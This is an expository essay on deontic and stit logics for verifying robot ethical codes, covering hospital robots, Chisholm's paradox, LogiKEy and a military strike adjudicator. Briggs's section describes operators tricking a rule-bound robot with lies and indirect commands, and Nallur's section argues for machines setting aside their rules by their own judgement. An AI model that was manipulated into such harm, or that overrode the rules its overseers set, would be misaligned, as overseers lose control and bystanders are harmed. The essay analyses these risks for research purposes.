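The robot's two choices are {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. Since a statement about what is about to happen can be true on one history and false on another, logicians evaluate every formula at a moment and on a history. Write Δ(α, A) for "agent α sees to it that A". Its truth condition is:

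Δ(α, A) is true at moment m on history h exactly when A is true at m on every history in the choice that contains h.

The operator applies only to outcomes that a choice guarantees. On h1, the robot sees to it that the patient gets the dose, because she gets it on both h1 and h2. The robot does not see to it that her pain eases, even though it does ease on h1, because the same choice leaves her in pain on h2.

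One side effect is that an agent counts as seeing to anything that nobody can now change. On a Tuesday, for example, the robot sees to it that it is Tuesday, because it is Tuesday on every history open to the robot. Identifying what the robot contributed requires excluding such cases.

When several agents choose at the same moment, stit logic assumes that their choices are independent, so every combination is possible. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, illustrate this with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, who are riding towards each other on a two-lane road. Each can keep left or right, and they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Jade cannot see to it by herself that they avoid a collision, because whether she keeps left or right, Kai may do the opposite. If both keep left, as British traffic law requires, they avoid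 a collision together.

### Horty's ought

In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), Horty gave each history a number for how good it is and used these numbers to define two oughts. The first is about how things should turn out. ○A is true at a moment if, among the histories through that moment, there is one on which A is true and A is also true on every history at least as good. If there are best histories, this means that A is true on all of them. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, describe this as a utilitarian generalisation of SDL, with the best histories in place of ideal worlds.

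Horty's gambling example shows why this ought gives bad guidance to an agent. Someone has five dollars and can either gamble it or refrain and keep it. Gambling yields either ten dollars or nothing, and the gambler has no control over which.

| Choice | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 or 0 |
| Refrain | 5 |

The best history is the one in which the agent gambles and wins. On that history the agent sees to it that it gambles, because it gambles on every history that its choice allows. So the formula ○Δ(agent, gamble) is true, which means that it ought to be the case that the agent sees to it that it gambles. But the example gives no reason to recommend gambling. The agent can choose to gamble but cannot choose to win, and the formula's truth depends only on the history in which the agent wins.

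The same reasoning would be dangerous in a hospital. Suppose a new drug will either cure a patient or kill her, while the standard drug will keep her stable. The best history is the one in which she is cured, so a robot that followed the first ought would have to give her the new drug.

Horty's second ought compares choices instead of single histories. If only chance is involved, one choice is at least as good as another when each of its histories is at least as good as every history of the other. If other agents are involved, the comparison has to be made separately for each thing they might do. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) treats the joint choice of all the other agents as a "state" of nature, because the agent cannot influence it. The definition then has three steps:

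1. Choice K is at least as good as choice L if, in every state, each history that K leaves possible is at least as good as every history that L leaves possible.
2. K dominates L if K is at least as good as L and L is not at least as good as K. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it.
3. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal choice guarantees A.

The third step assumes that the agent has a finite number of choices, but Horty's general definition also covers infinitely many. The formula ⊙(α, A) stands for this ought and is read "α ought to see to it that A".

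In the gambling example, neither choice dominates the other, because gambling can yield either 0 or 10, while refraining yields 5. Both choices are therefore optimal, and ⊙(agent, gamble) and ⊙(agent, refrain) are both false. This is how "it ought to be that the agent sees to it that it gambles" can be true while "the agent ought to see to it that it gambles" is false.

The two oughts can also differ in the other direction. Suppose refraining were worth ten dollars for certain, while gambling still yielded ten or nothing. Refraining would then dominate gambling, so the agent ought to refrain. But the history in which the agent gambles and wins would also be among the best, so in the first sense of ought, it would be false that the agent ought to be refraining.

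Horty's ought produces few obligations and therefore many permissions, because his logic permits any action the agent is not obliged to avoid. The gambler may gamble, and the robot may give the patient the drug that could kill her. Dominance therefore doesn't stop a robot that acts only on proved permissions from giving the drug. Overseers who want to rule the drug out have to write that into the code. Neither choice would dominate the other even if the drug killed only one patient in a million, because the odds don't affect dominance. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), as its title indicates, takes a different approach in which likelihoods count.

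Under this definition, an agent can do whatever it ought to do. There is always at least one optimal choice, and if the agent ought to see to it that A, that choice guarantees A, so the agent can see to it that A by making that choice. Lyon and van Berkel derive this version of the old principle that "ought" implies "can" as a theorem. SDL has no such theorem, because it has no formula for what an agent is able to do.

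### From definitions to proofs

The 2006 method encodes a logic's proof system rather than its semantics, so it needed axioms and rules that match Horty's definitions. Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (2004) supplied them for a simplified version of Horty's semantics. Bringsjord and colleagues call the result MADL, for Murakami-axiomatised deontic logic.

An axiomatisation should be sound, meaning it proves only formulas that are true in every model, and complete, meaning it proves all such formulas. Murakami proved completeness by constructing, for any unprovable formula, a finite model in which it is false. Because these models are finite, the logic is also decidable, so a program can in principle always determine whether a formula has a proof, which is impossible for first-order logic in general.

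Murakami, who axiomatised this logic, concluded that it does not differ essentially from SDL, because its deontic operators satisfy the same basic laws and so produce the same paradoxes. For example, if every optimal choice guarantees that the agent mails the letter, then every optimal choice also guarantees that the agent mails or burns it. She recommended investigating nonmonotonic operators for agency.

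Her verdict is compatible with the gambling example. The operators ○ and ⊙ have the same laws for how one obligation follows from another, but they can differ on which obligations an agent has. For a robot, that difference may matter more than the shared laws.

The 2005 implementation in Athena let people verify proofs in Horty's logic. According to Lyon and van Berkel, it left three things open: a search that is sure to stop, the automatic construction of explicit proofs, and an explanation when the search for a proof fails. Their own algorithm takes any formula of the logic and returns either a proof or a countermodel. They apply it to three questions that a robot's controller would need to ask:

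- Does the agent have a certain duty, given the code and the facts?
- Would a choice that the agent is considering comply with its duties?
- Can the agent still meet all its duties together?

The last question would arise on a ward whenever a delay in one room threatened an appointment in another. But the logic covers only a single moment, so programmers would have to translate deadlines into facts about the present choice. A later paper, *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), adds time explicitly. It describes a logic that can express a duty persisting from one step to the next, and shows that this logic is also decidable.

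### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues tested their method on an imaginary hospital set in 2020, where robots and software agents deliver most of the care. Two robots, R1 and R2, work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should gradually come off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after patient H2, who is in fair condition but has extreme pain that only a very costly medication can control.

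Each robot could do something harmful. R1 could end H1's life support without human authorisation to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without transplants. The article calls this action *term*. R2 could delay H2's pain medication to save money for a hospital that is short of funds, which the article calls *delay*.

The overseers have four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J\* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense and applies to R2, and O\* extends it to R1. In formulas:

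- J → ⊙(R1, term): if J is in force, R1 ought to see to it that H1's life support ends.
- J\* → J, and J\* → ⊙(R2, delay): if J\* is in force, so is J, and R2 ought to see to it that H2's medication is late.
- O → ⊙(R2, ¬delay): if O is in force, R2 ought to see to it that the medication is not late.
- O\* → O, and O\* → ⊙(R1, ¬term): if O\* is in force, so is O, and R1 ought to see to it that life support continues.

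The article's English version of J\* assigns R1 the duty to delay the medication, while the formula assigns it to R2. The surrounding text makes clear that the formula is right. The mistake is harmless in an illustration, but a theorem prover would not have caught it, because it processes only the formulas.

Next, the overseers label the four possible outcomes. A plus sign marks a good outcome, a minus sign marks a bad one, and exclamation marks make either stronger.

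| | R2 gives the medication on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 continues life support** | (+!!) | (−) |
| **R1 ends life support** | (−!) | (−!!) |

Each cell corresponds to a formula. The formula for the best outcome, Δ(R1, ¬term) ∧ Δ(R2, ¬delay) → (+!!), means that if R1 sees to it that life support continues and R2 sees to it that the medication is on time, the outcome is (+!!).

The last premise concerns the robots' behaviour. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations, where R stands for either robot:

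⊙(R, ⊙(R, P)) → Δ(R, P).

If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. The article uses a meeting as an example of the doubled "ought". You may simply be obliged to arrive on time, but your obligation is more severe if you are obliged to see to it that you are obliged to arrive on time.

The overseers then ask of each code whether (+!!) is provable from it. The answer is yes for O\* and no for the other three. The proof for O\* runs as follows:

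1. Suppose O\*.
2. O\* → O gives O.
3. O gives ⊙(R2, ¬delay).
4. O\* gives ⊙(R1, ¬term).
5. Lines 3 and 4 become ⊙(R2, ⊙(R2, ¬delay)) and ⊙(R1, ⊙(R1, ¬term)).
6. The premise about stringent obligations gives Δ(R2, ¬delay) and Δ(R1, ¬term).
7. The formula for the best outcome gives (+!!).

The proof from O alone establishes that R2 gives the medication on time, but O contains nothing about R1. A model finder could therefore produce a situation in which O is in force, R2 does its duty, and R1 ends H1's life. Under J, R1 has a duty to do so. Under J\*, reasoning like that in the seven lines leads to the worst outcome, (−!!).

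According to the article, readers who distrust the result can check it with any standard first-order theorem prover. They encode the deontic operators as functions and use a relation T to mark which formulas are theorems. The rule that O\* obliges R1 to continue life support becomes "O-star ==> T(o(r1,n(term)))", where *o* stands for "ought" and *n* for negation.

### The premises that carry the result

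The article concludes that neither robot can perform a misdeed if O\* is in force. That conclusion depends on line 6, where the robots do what they ought to do. The premise behind that line is not a theorem of Horty's logic, because agents in that logic can break their obligations. Lyon and van Berkel write a formula for this case, in which Jade ought to cycle on the left, could do so, and sees to it that she does not. The formula is consistent, and it remains consistent if her obligation is iterated.

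Bringsjord and colleagues leave the proof of stringency to human oversight and an interactive reasoning system. They remark that the formula has the same form as the modal logic theorem ◇□P → □P, by which anything possibly necessary is necessary. The resemblance is weaker than they suggest, because the theorem has □ on both sides of the arrow, whereas the premise about robots has an obligation on the left and an action on the right. Reasoning about obligations alone therefore cannot show that a robot fulfils them.

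Line 5 has a separate problem. The four codes contain only plain obligations, such as ⊙(R1, ¬term), but the premise about behaviour applies only to iterated ones. The article does not justify the step from plain to iterated obligations, and there are two ways to supply what is missing.

One option is to use Horty's semantics. An agent's obligations at a moment depend on which of its choices are optimal, and those are the same on every history through the moment. So if ⊙(R1, ¬term) is true on one history, it is true on all of them, including every history in R1's optimal choices. By the definition of ⊙, the iterated obligation is then true as well. This makes line 5 valid, but it also removes the difference between plain and stringent obligations. The premise about behaviour now means that the robots do everything they ought to do.

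The second repair is to keep the distinction that the meeting example was meant to illustrate. The overseers would then have to rewrite the codes with iterated obligations and decide whether each duty is stringent. The first repair is simpler and fits the logic better, although it shows how much the example assumes.

Assuming that robots comply is not unreasonable if engineers can build them to comply. The method's safeguard should secure part of that compliance, since it prevents R1 from ending life support under O\*. But the safeguard cannot make R2 deliver the medication, so engineers need separate evidence that R2 will.

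The formulas also omit the safeguard that a robot acts only when it can prove the action is permitted, and including it would change one of the four answers. O contains no permission for R1 to end life support, so R1 would leave it on, and if R2 also did its duty, O would also secure the best outcome. The four answers therefore compare codes for robots that fulfil their obligations but are otherwise free to do anything.

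The overseers also rank the outcomes, write the conditions for the best one, and ask the theorem prover about it by name. The prover treats (+!!) and (−) as mere symbols, and no formula ranks one above the other. Here the conditions for (+!!) are exactly the two duties in O\*, so O\* unsurprisingly secures it. With two robots and two actions, anyone can see this without a computer. A proof would be more informative for a code with hundreds of rules, whose combined consequences nobody can work out by hand.

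Horty's logic could have produced the duties in O\* from the ranking without any code. If the four labels are treated as values, the duties follow from his definition of dominance. If R1 ends life support, R2's giving the medication on time leads to (−!) and delaying it leads to (−!!). If R1 continues life support, giving it on time leads to (+!!) and delaying it leads to (−). Giving it on time is better in both states, so R2 ought to do it. The comparison has to be made state by state, because the worse result of giving the medication on time, (−!), is worse than the better result of delaying it, (−). By similar reasoning, R1 ought to continue life support.

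Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately left open whether their labels measured utility, since they wanted the method to work for codes of any kind. As a result, their example uses Horty's operators but not his account of where obligations come from, and the overseers supply the obligations instead. Someone who favoured J would presumably rank the outcomes differently, because ending H1's life could save five others, and dominance would then yield different duties.

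Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, reconstructed the example in SDL, without a logic of action, citing Murakami's view that the two logics are not essentially different. They put each robot's name inside a statement, so that J became J → ○act(R1, term). They also assumed that the formulas about outcomes hold in the ideal worlds as well as the actual one, since otherwise nothing would connect the robots' duties with the results. Using their theorem prover, Hyper, they found in less than three seconds, including translation, that only O\* guarantees the best outcome.

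Furbach and colleagues asked a different question, which required no premise about compliance. Their program searched for a contradiction between O\* and the statement that the best outcome is permitted not to occur. Finding one shows that the best outcome occurs in every ideal world, where everyone does what they ought to. They say this shows that the outcome "will come to pass", but that follows only if the actual robots also comply. If a robot or a nurse breaks a rule, the proof no longer applies. SDL also has trouble with duties that arise from a breach, as Chisholm showed with a paradox in 1963.

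SDL could reproduce the hospital result because each robot's action has a fixed effect once the other robot has acted. For example, chance does not affect the outcome after R1 decides whether to end life support. The gambling example is better evidence that robots need a logic of action, because the agent there controls its action but not the outcome.

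## The objection that these logics miss the decisions machines face

The two robots in the intensive care example always do their duty, and nobody else on the ward gets in their way. Bringsjord and colleagues themselves worried about robots that have to work with people who break rules. Critics can widen this worry into the objection that deontic logics suit tidy puzzles and miss what matters in the decisions machines really face. The objection combines four claims:

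1. The logics give wrong verdicts in ordinary cases.
2. If a code contradicts itself, every action becomes provably permitted.
3. Ethical rules apply only through facts and concepts that no logic supplies.
4. The worked examples are toys, with little about time, probability or planning.

These claims need separate answers, because a logician can repair a bad inference but cannot supply a missing fact.

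### The surgeon who does not operate

Chisholm's paradox is the best-known case of a wrong verdict. In the version that Bringsjord and colleagues give, a surgeon named Jones fails to perform a lifesaving operation. Let s stand for "Jones performs the surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to perform it":

1. ○s: Jones ought to operate.
2. ○(s → t): it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to.
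3. ¬s → ○¬t: if he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
4. ¬s: Jones does not operate.

Nothing here is far-fetched, and Bringsjord and colleagues were willing to bet that it has happened in some hospital. But SDL turns it into a contradiction:

5. Line 2 gives ○s → ○t, by axiom A2.
6. Lines 1 and 5 give ○t.
7. Lines 3 and 4 give ○¬t.
8. Line 6 gives ¬○¬t, by axiom A3, and this contradicts line 7.

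Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies once another obligation has been violated. Institutions have many such obligations. A nurse who gives the wrong drug ought to report it, and a company that overcharges a customer ought to refund the money.

"Ought" stands outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Translating both lines the same way removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 2 becomes s → ○t, it follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent. Line 4 would also imply that if Jones operates, he ought to rob the patient. If line 3 becomes ○(¬s → ¬t), it follows from line 1 alone, and so does the opposite instruction, ○(¬s → t). Pigozzi and van der Torre, in their survey in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, explain that logicians speak of a paradox because the English sentences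 are consistent and none follows from the others, but their translations into SDL always lose one of these two features.

The step from ○s to ○(¬s → ¬t) is the inference behind Ross's paradox, in which a duty to mail a letter entails a duty to mail it or burn it. The derived duty seems harmless as long as the robot can mail the letter. But suppose the post office has closed and the robot is programmed to fulfil as many of its duties as it still can. Burning the letter would fulfil the derived duty, so the robot would have a reason to burn it.

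Horty's logic of action does not avoid Chisholm's contradiction. His operator ⊙ satisfies laws of the same form as A2 and A3, so the derivation still works if "Jones ought to see to it that" replaces "it ought to be the case that".

Adding times, or stating who owes each duty, helps with some versions. Suppose Smith ought not to rob Jones, but ought to go to prison if he does. The robbery comes first, so a logic with explicit times can assign the two duties to different moments. But Prakken and Sergot devised a version in which time plays no part. In their example, there ought to be no dog, but there is one. If there is a dog, there ought to be a sign, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign.

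### What a contradiction permits

Once a robot's premises contain a contradiction, a proof that any given action is permitted takes only four lines. Take R1, the intensive care robot, and let E stand for "R1 is permitted to end H1's life support". Suppose R1's premises include the three rules about Jones and a record that he has not operated:

1. ○¬t, from the third rule and the record.
2. ¬○¬t, from the first two rules and A3.
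3. ○¬t ∨ E, from line 1, because a true statement stays true when "or" joins it to any other.
4. E, from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first alternative.

H1 has no connection with Jones or his patient. The same steps also prove that R1 is forbidden to end H1's life support, but the safeguard checks only whether permission can be proved, and it can. A robot designed to hold back by default would therefore be free to do anything.

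Checking the code in advance would not have revealed this contradiction, because the three rules are consistent on their own. A model finder can show this by producing a situation in which Jones operates and tells the patient. The contradiction appears only when the record of his failure is added to the premises. Overseers therefore have to test the code together with the ways people might violate it.

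Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, found the same structure in an example based on a real law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, for example with the person's consent, and to erase without delay any data they process unlawfully. Benzmüller and his co-authors added a contractual duty to keep data that a company has processed lawfully, and the fact that someone had unlawfully processed the data of a man named Peter.

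They encoded all this in SDL and queried theorem provers. The provers derived both that the company ought to erase Peter's data and that it ought to keep them. They also derived an obligation to kill Mary, who appears in the encoding only as a second name on the list of individuals. One prover proved the contradiction itself within a few milliseconds.

This rules out SDL for a robot that works among fallible people, but not deontic logic in general, because logicians have spent decades designing systems for these cases.

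### Obligations that depend on circumstances

Dyadic deontic logics have an operator with two places. The formula ○(q/p) means "given p, it ought to be that q". In system E, which the Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist devised, a relation of betterness compares possible worlds, and ○(q/p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds among those where p is true. Jones's three duties become ○s, ○(t/s) and ○(¬t/¬s). A ranking of four worlds makes all of them true:

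| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Operates, and tells the patient he is going to |
| 2 | Operates without telling the patient |
| 3 | Does not operate, and does not say that he will |
| 4 | Does not operate, but tells the patient he is going to |

The first world is the best overall, so Jones ought to operate. It is also the best of the worlds in which he operates, so if he operates, he ought to tell the patient that he will. The third world is the best of those in which he does not operate, so if he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. We can now add the premise that he does not operate without contradicting the others.

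Benzmüller and colleagues repeated the data protection test in system E. The model finder Nitpick produced a situation in which all the rules were true and somebody had broken one of them, which shows that the rules don't contradict each other in that case. It produced another in which nobody had a duty to kill Mary. The theorem provers also searched for a contradiction but ran out of time, which alone would not have shown that there was none.

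Programmers still have to query such a system correctly. Without a condition, ○ concerns the best worlds overall, and in those worlds Jones operates. System E therefore proves ○t, that he ought to tell the patient he is going to operate, even after he has failed to operate. A robot that carries messages for Jones would mislead the patient if it relied on that formula. It needs to determine what Jones ought to do given ¬s, and in general it must include every relevant fact in the condition.

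Adding facts can cancel a duty, because ○(q/p) does not imply ○(q/p ∧ r). The logic needs this feature, since breaking a rule can change what people ought to do next, but it also lets irrelevant facts cancel a duty. For example, a patient's claim to morphine could lapse because it is Tuesday. Benzmüller and colleagues used a theorem prover to confirm a partial remedy. If betterness is transitive (if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third), then ○(q/p) and ¬○(¬r/p) together imply ○(q/p ∧ r). So if a patient in severe pain ought to get morphine, and her pain does not imply that it ought not to be Tuesday, then she ought to get morphine on Tuesdays too. But the robot must also prove the second premise, which few people would think to write into a code.

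Defeasible logics, which are nonmonotonic, make such premises unnecessary. One framework that can accommodate defeasible rules is input/output logic. It treats a norm as a pair (a, b), "if a, then b", which is neither true nor false. Facts go in, and the obligations that they trigger come out. For the data protection case there are three norms:

- whatever the facts, process the data lawfully;
- if the processing was unlawful, erase the data;
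- if the processing was lawful, do not erase the data.

Unlawful processing triggers the first two norms but not the third. The duty to process lawfully remains in the output as a violated duty and conflicts with nothing. In their earlier paper *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller and colleagues report that provers confirmed the duty to erase in a few milliseconds. Nitpick found countermodels for two further queries, correctly answering no to both.

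These logics resolve Chisholm's case, so Jones's failure no longer permits R1 to end a life. Other contradictions can still arise, because people can write two rules that require opposite things in the same circumstances. Some deontic logics allow for this by dropping axiom A3, so that ○p and ○¬p can both be true without implying every other statement. But a code that contains both ○p and ¬○p is still inconsistent in those logics.

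### Rules that people break for good reasons

A consistent code may still lead to a decision that nobody on the ward would accept. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, sets out rival views on whether a machine should ever be able to depart from its rules. Vivek Nallur, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, thinks it should. He gives the example of a telepresence robot, which follows an elderly patient with a camera and a microphone so that relatives and carers can look in. A carer may need to see the patient in her bedroom, where she expects privacy. Reasoning from duties and from consequences may lead to different conclusions about turning on the camera.

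Nallur points out that people sometimes deliberately break rules to benefit someone else, and he wants a machine that can do the same. It would have several methods of ethical reasoning. When these disagreed, it would apply whichever principle the people immediately affected prefer for that kind of case. He concedes that a machine able to set aside one method could also set aside all of them.

That concession is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee of the machine's behaviour. But Nallur's evidence also gives some support to the other side. He and his colleagues learned from medical experts and carers that specific, measurable features of a case determine which value should come first. If so, overseers can write those features into the rule. For instance, they could permit the robot to turn on the bedroom camera if a sensor has detected a fall and the patient has not answered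 a call. The robot can then help her without breaking any rule.

This works only for exceptions somebody foresaw. In other cases, the 2006 method has the robot stop and consult people, while Nallur's machine would choose for itself. His approach is more attractive where waiting does harm and nobody is available to answer. In the camera example, however, a carer is by definition trying to look in, so the robot has somebody to ask.

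### Testing codes in rival logics

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues were still working to adapt and mechanise logics for violated duties. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that the literature now contains so many solutions that some researchers doubt whether contrary-to-duty obligations (those that apply when another duty is violated) are still a challenge. But logicians have not agreed on one solution, and Benzmüller and colleagues expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to continue for a long time. The disagreement matters to the proposal because an action may be provably permitted in one logic and not in another.

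Benzmüller and colleagues respond with LogiKEy, a method for trying out logics and codes together. Writing a theorem prover for each new deontic logic takes a great deal of labour. LogiKEy avoids this by translating them all into higher-order logic, which extends first-order logic so that "for every" can range over properties and functions as well as individual things. A deontic formula becomes a property that some possible worlds have and others lack. The translation of ○(q/p), for example, is:

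For every world w, if p is true at w, and w is at least as good as every world where p is true, then q is true at w.

Translating all of system E into higher-order logic takes about 30 lines of code in Isabelle/HOL, a program for building and checking proofs in that logic. Existing theorem provers and model finders can then work on the translation directly. Benzmüller and two colleagues proved on paper that the translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

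The work has three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal code, and the application. People formalise a code in a logic they have chosen, use a model finder to check that it is consistent, and use theorem provers to see whether it has the consequences they expect. If it does not, they can revise the code or replace the logic. In the data protection example, the rules were sensible, and changing the logic while keeping their content removed the duty to kill Mary.

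David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller applied the method to a much richer theory, the philosopher Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being, because acting for any purpose requires both. He argued that they must also accept that all other such agents have the same right. Isabelle/HOL verified a detailed derivation of this conclusion from explicit premises, and the theorem provers helped reveal and fix some minor problems in Gewirth's argument.

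This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deontic logic can handle only two robots with two actions each. But arguing at length for a general principle is different from deciding what to do on a ward. The formalisation defines a right as an obligation on others not to interfere, and it leaves "interferes with" undefined, constrained only by a few axioms. Nobody could use the proof to determine whether switching on a bedroom camera interferes with the patient's well-being or protects it.

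LogiKEy is the best available answer to the danger of contradictory codes, because overseers can use it to test a code against violations before a robot relies on it. However, the test does not work equally well for every logic. In a master's thesis, Paul Meder translated a version of stit logic that combines action with time, which a robot with a timetable needs. In experiments like the one on data protection, the model finders gave no answer, because they search finite models and this logic is true only in infinite ones. The discrete-time stit logic published in 2025 is more promising because it is decidable. In 2019, Benzmüller and colleagues left the use of LogiKEy in autonomous cars, smart homes and social robots to future research.

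### A robot with a single rule

A machine needs facts that no choice of logic can supply, such as whether a patient is allergic to morphine. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Gordon Briggs shows that this problem remains even when the ethics is as simple as possible. He imagines a robot in a room with several towers of soda cans in different colours. Its one ethical rule is not to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody who is absent, and the operator owns the rest. Since the rule is trivial to apply, any misconduct must result from what the robot knows or fails to know.

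The first robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower. The operator then orders it to face the tower and go straight ahead, and it drives through the cans, because its knowledge doesn't connect going straight with towers falling. Programmers can add that connection, but they then need to cover a red tower hidden behind another one, and a neighbouring tower that would topple into it. There are more cases to cover if the robot can throw things, move towers or repaint them. Even if the programmers could cover every case, the robot might spend so long checking for possible tricks that it never did anything useful.

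Briggs next considers an operator who lies. The second robot believes whatever people tell it, so when the operator claims that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, it knocks the tower down. The third trusts its sensors over the operator's word, but it still knocks the tower down when the operator says that the owner has just given him the red tower. The fourth stops believing anyone who has given it an unethical order. This stops the liar, but it makes the robot useless to honest people who forgot which tower was whose, because it no longer listens to their explanations.

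To tell a mistake from malice, the robot would have to establish that the operator knows the rule, knows his order will destroy the tower, and still wants the robot to carry it out. Briggs suggests that the robot could ask. If it responded to "go straight" by warning that this would knock over the red tower, an honest operator would withdraw the order, but a dishonest one could lie again. The robot would then have to judge the operator's honesty from his own further statements.

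Briggs reasoned about these robots and did not report trials of them, but his cases don't depend on details that a trial might have changed. His first robot acts unless it finds a prohibition. The 2006 proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues would instead require a proof of permission. If the code permitted driving only when no protected tower would fall, the robot would have to prove that none would, so it would stand still whenever something blocked its view. This requirement would not protect against the lies, because a robot that accepted "the owner gave the tower to the operator" as a premise could validly prove that it had permission.

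Briggs also considers the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal to let a human operator override a military robot's ethical controls after entering credentials, which the system would keep for later review. This would get a paralysed robot moving again. But in Briggs's story the operator is the person the robot has reason to distrust, and the record would deter him from misusing the override only if he feared the review.

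Bringsjord and colleagues restrict their method to domains for which people can write a code. This answers part of the objection, because a hospital's code covers a limited range of drugs and procedures, and the method requires an explicit list of the kinds of action that robots and people perform there. But Briggs chose a domain with a one-sentence code, and the robot still had trouble establishing the facts. Restricting who can supply the facts would help more. If the robot accepted changes of ownership only from a register that the operator could not edit, the story about the gift would not deceive it. A hospital can likewise make sure that only doctors enter prescriptions. But a register would not help the robot predict which towers will fall.

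### What counts as harm

Concepts raise a similar problem. Bringsjord and colleagues show how one might formalise Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", by which a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm:

∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙(x, ¬p))).

For every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not happen. They offer this formula to show that the law needs a more expressive logic than their hospital example did. In a theorem prover, the symbol "Injurious" has no meaning until somebody adds premises about what injures whom. A surgeon's incision injures the patient, and morphine slows her breathing while it relieves her pain. If the overseers classify both as injurious, the robot has a duty to prevent both. Exempting them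 because the benefit is greater is an ethical judgement, even though it looks like a definition.

Taken literally, the formula also obliges every robot to prevent every injury to every human being. In Horty's logic an agent can do whatever it ought to do, so every robot would be able to prevent every injury. If the premises also include a record of one injury that a robot could not prevent, they contradict each other, and R1 can again prove that it may end H1's life support. Overseers could avoid this by limiting the law to injuries that the robot can prevent, and they would discover the need for this limit if they used a model finder to test the formula on a single accident.

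Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge the wider difficulty, which lawyers call "open texture". Legislators often leave concepts vague on purpose so that courts can interpret them in context. LogiKEy doesn't remove the vagueness, but people can use it to try out definitions and see what follows from each. If a proposed definition of "harm" forbade surgery, for example, they would quickly discover the problem, though they would still have to find a better definition themselves.

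### Conflicting reports

Robots will often have to act on information that is uncertain, changing and contradictory. Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Michael Giancola address this problem in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*. They describe an "adjudicator", a program that receives reports from several machines and determines whether an ethical principle permits an action.

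In their scenario, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack on civilians. There may also be civilians inside, and the squad wants to know whether it may destroy the building. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, a principle from the just war tradition for acts that have both good and bad effects. The doctrine permits an act if it meets five conditions:

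- the act is not forbidden in itself;
- its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount;
- the agent intends only the good effects;
- the agent does not intend any of the bad effects;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

The reports are relevant only to the condition on the balance of good and bad effects, because no other condition depends on who is in the building. The adjudicator's logic attaches a time to each belief and grades beliefs by strength. A belief has level 1 if at least one other agent holds it. It reaches level 2 if holding it is more reasonable than suspending judgement, level 3 if it is also more reasonable than believing the opposite, and level 4 if every agent holds it. Roughly, one belief is more reasonable than another if more agents hold it.

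Four reports arrive in turn. The last column gives the strength of the adjudicator's belief that the strike fails the condition.

| Source | Report | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | Nobody is inside | 3 |
| Low-altitude drone with a software fault | Somebody is inside and not inside | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar | Two people are assembling a weapon | 1 |
| Low-altitude drone after repair | The people are civilians with a car engine | 3 |

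The adjudicator concludes that the doctrine does not permit the strike. The faulty drone's report does not make everything provable, because the premises record only that the drone believes a contradiction, which can be true without the contradiction itself being true. This protects the adjudicator against inconsistency that comes from the sensors rather than the code, which a better deontic logic would not prevent.

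The grading of beliefs is less convincing. After the second report, one machine believes that the strike fails the condition and one suspends judgement. If a tie counts in favour of belief, the definitions give level 3, and if it does not, they give level 1, so it is hard to see where level 2 comes from. The final verdict rests on two machines against one, but those two disagree about the facts. The high-altitude drone reported an empty building, while the repaired drone reported civilians inside it. If the repaired drone is right, the high-altitude drone is wrong, but the high-altitude drone's report still counts towards the verdict. Bringsjord and his co-authors stress that their approach examines the arguments behind each report, but the definition they apply here only counts the machines on each side. The verdict is suitably cautious for a decision about bombing a building, but the same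 method could produce a reckless verdict from a different set of reports.

They acknowledge that they had implemented only part of the reasoning in their theorem prover and had not finished building it into a robot's operating system. They assumed that the machines could recognise people, weapons and engines, and left perception to other researchers. In reply to the complaint that somebody has to write the system's knowledge by hand, they say that they plan to connect the system to existing databases of general knowledge, and that automated reasoning might produce new knowledge from what a machine perceives.

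The work partly answers the charge that the examples are toys. It includes changing information, degrees of belief and a measure of benefit that adds up effects over time. However, the degrees of belief are not probabilities, so the adjudicator cannot weigh a one per cent chance of civilians against a fifty per cent chance. A version of stit logic with expected utility includes likelihoods, but it was designed for agents' choices, not for resolving conflicting reports.

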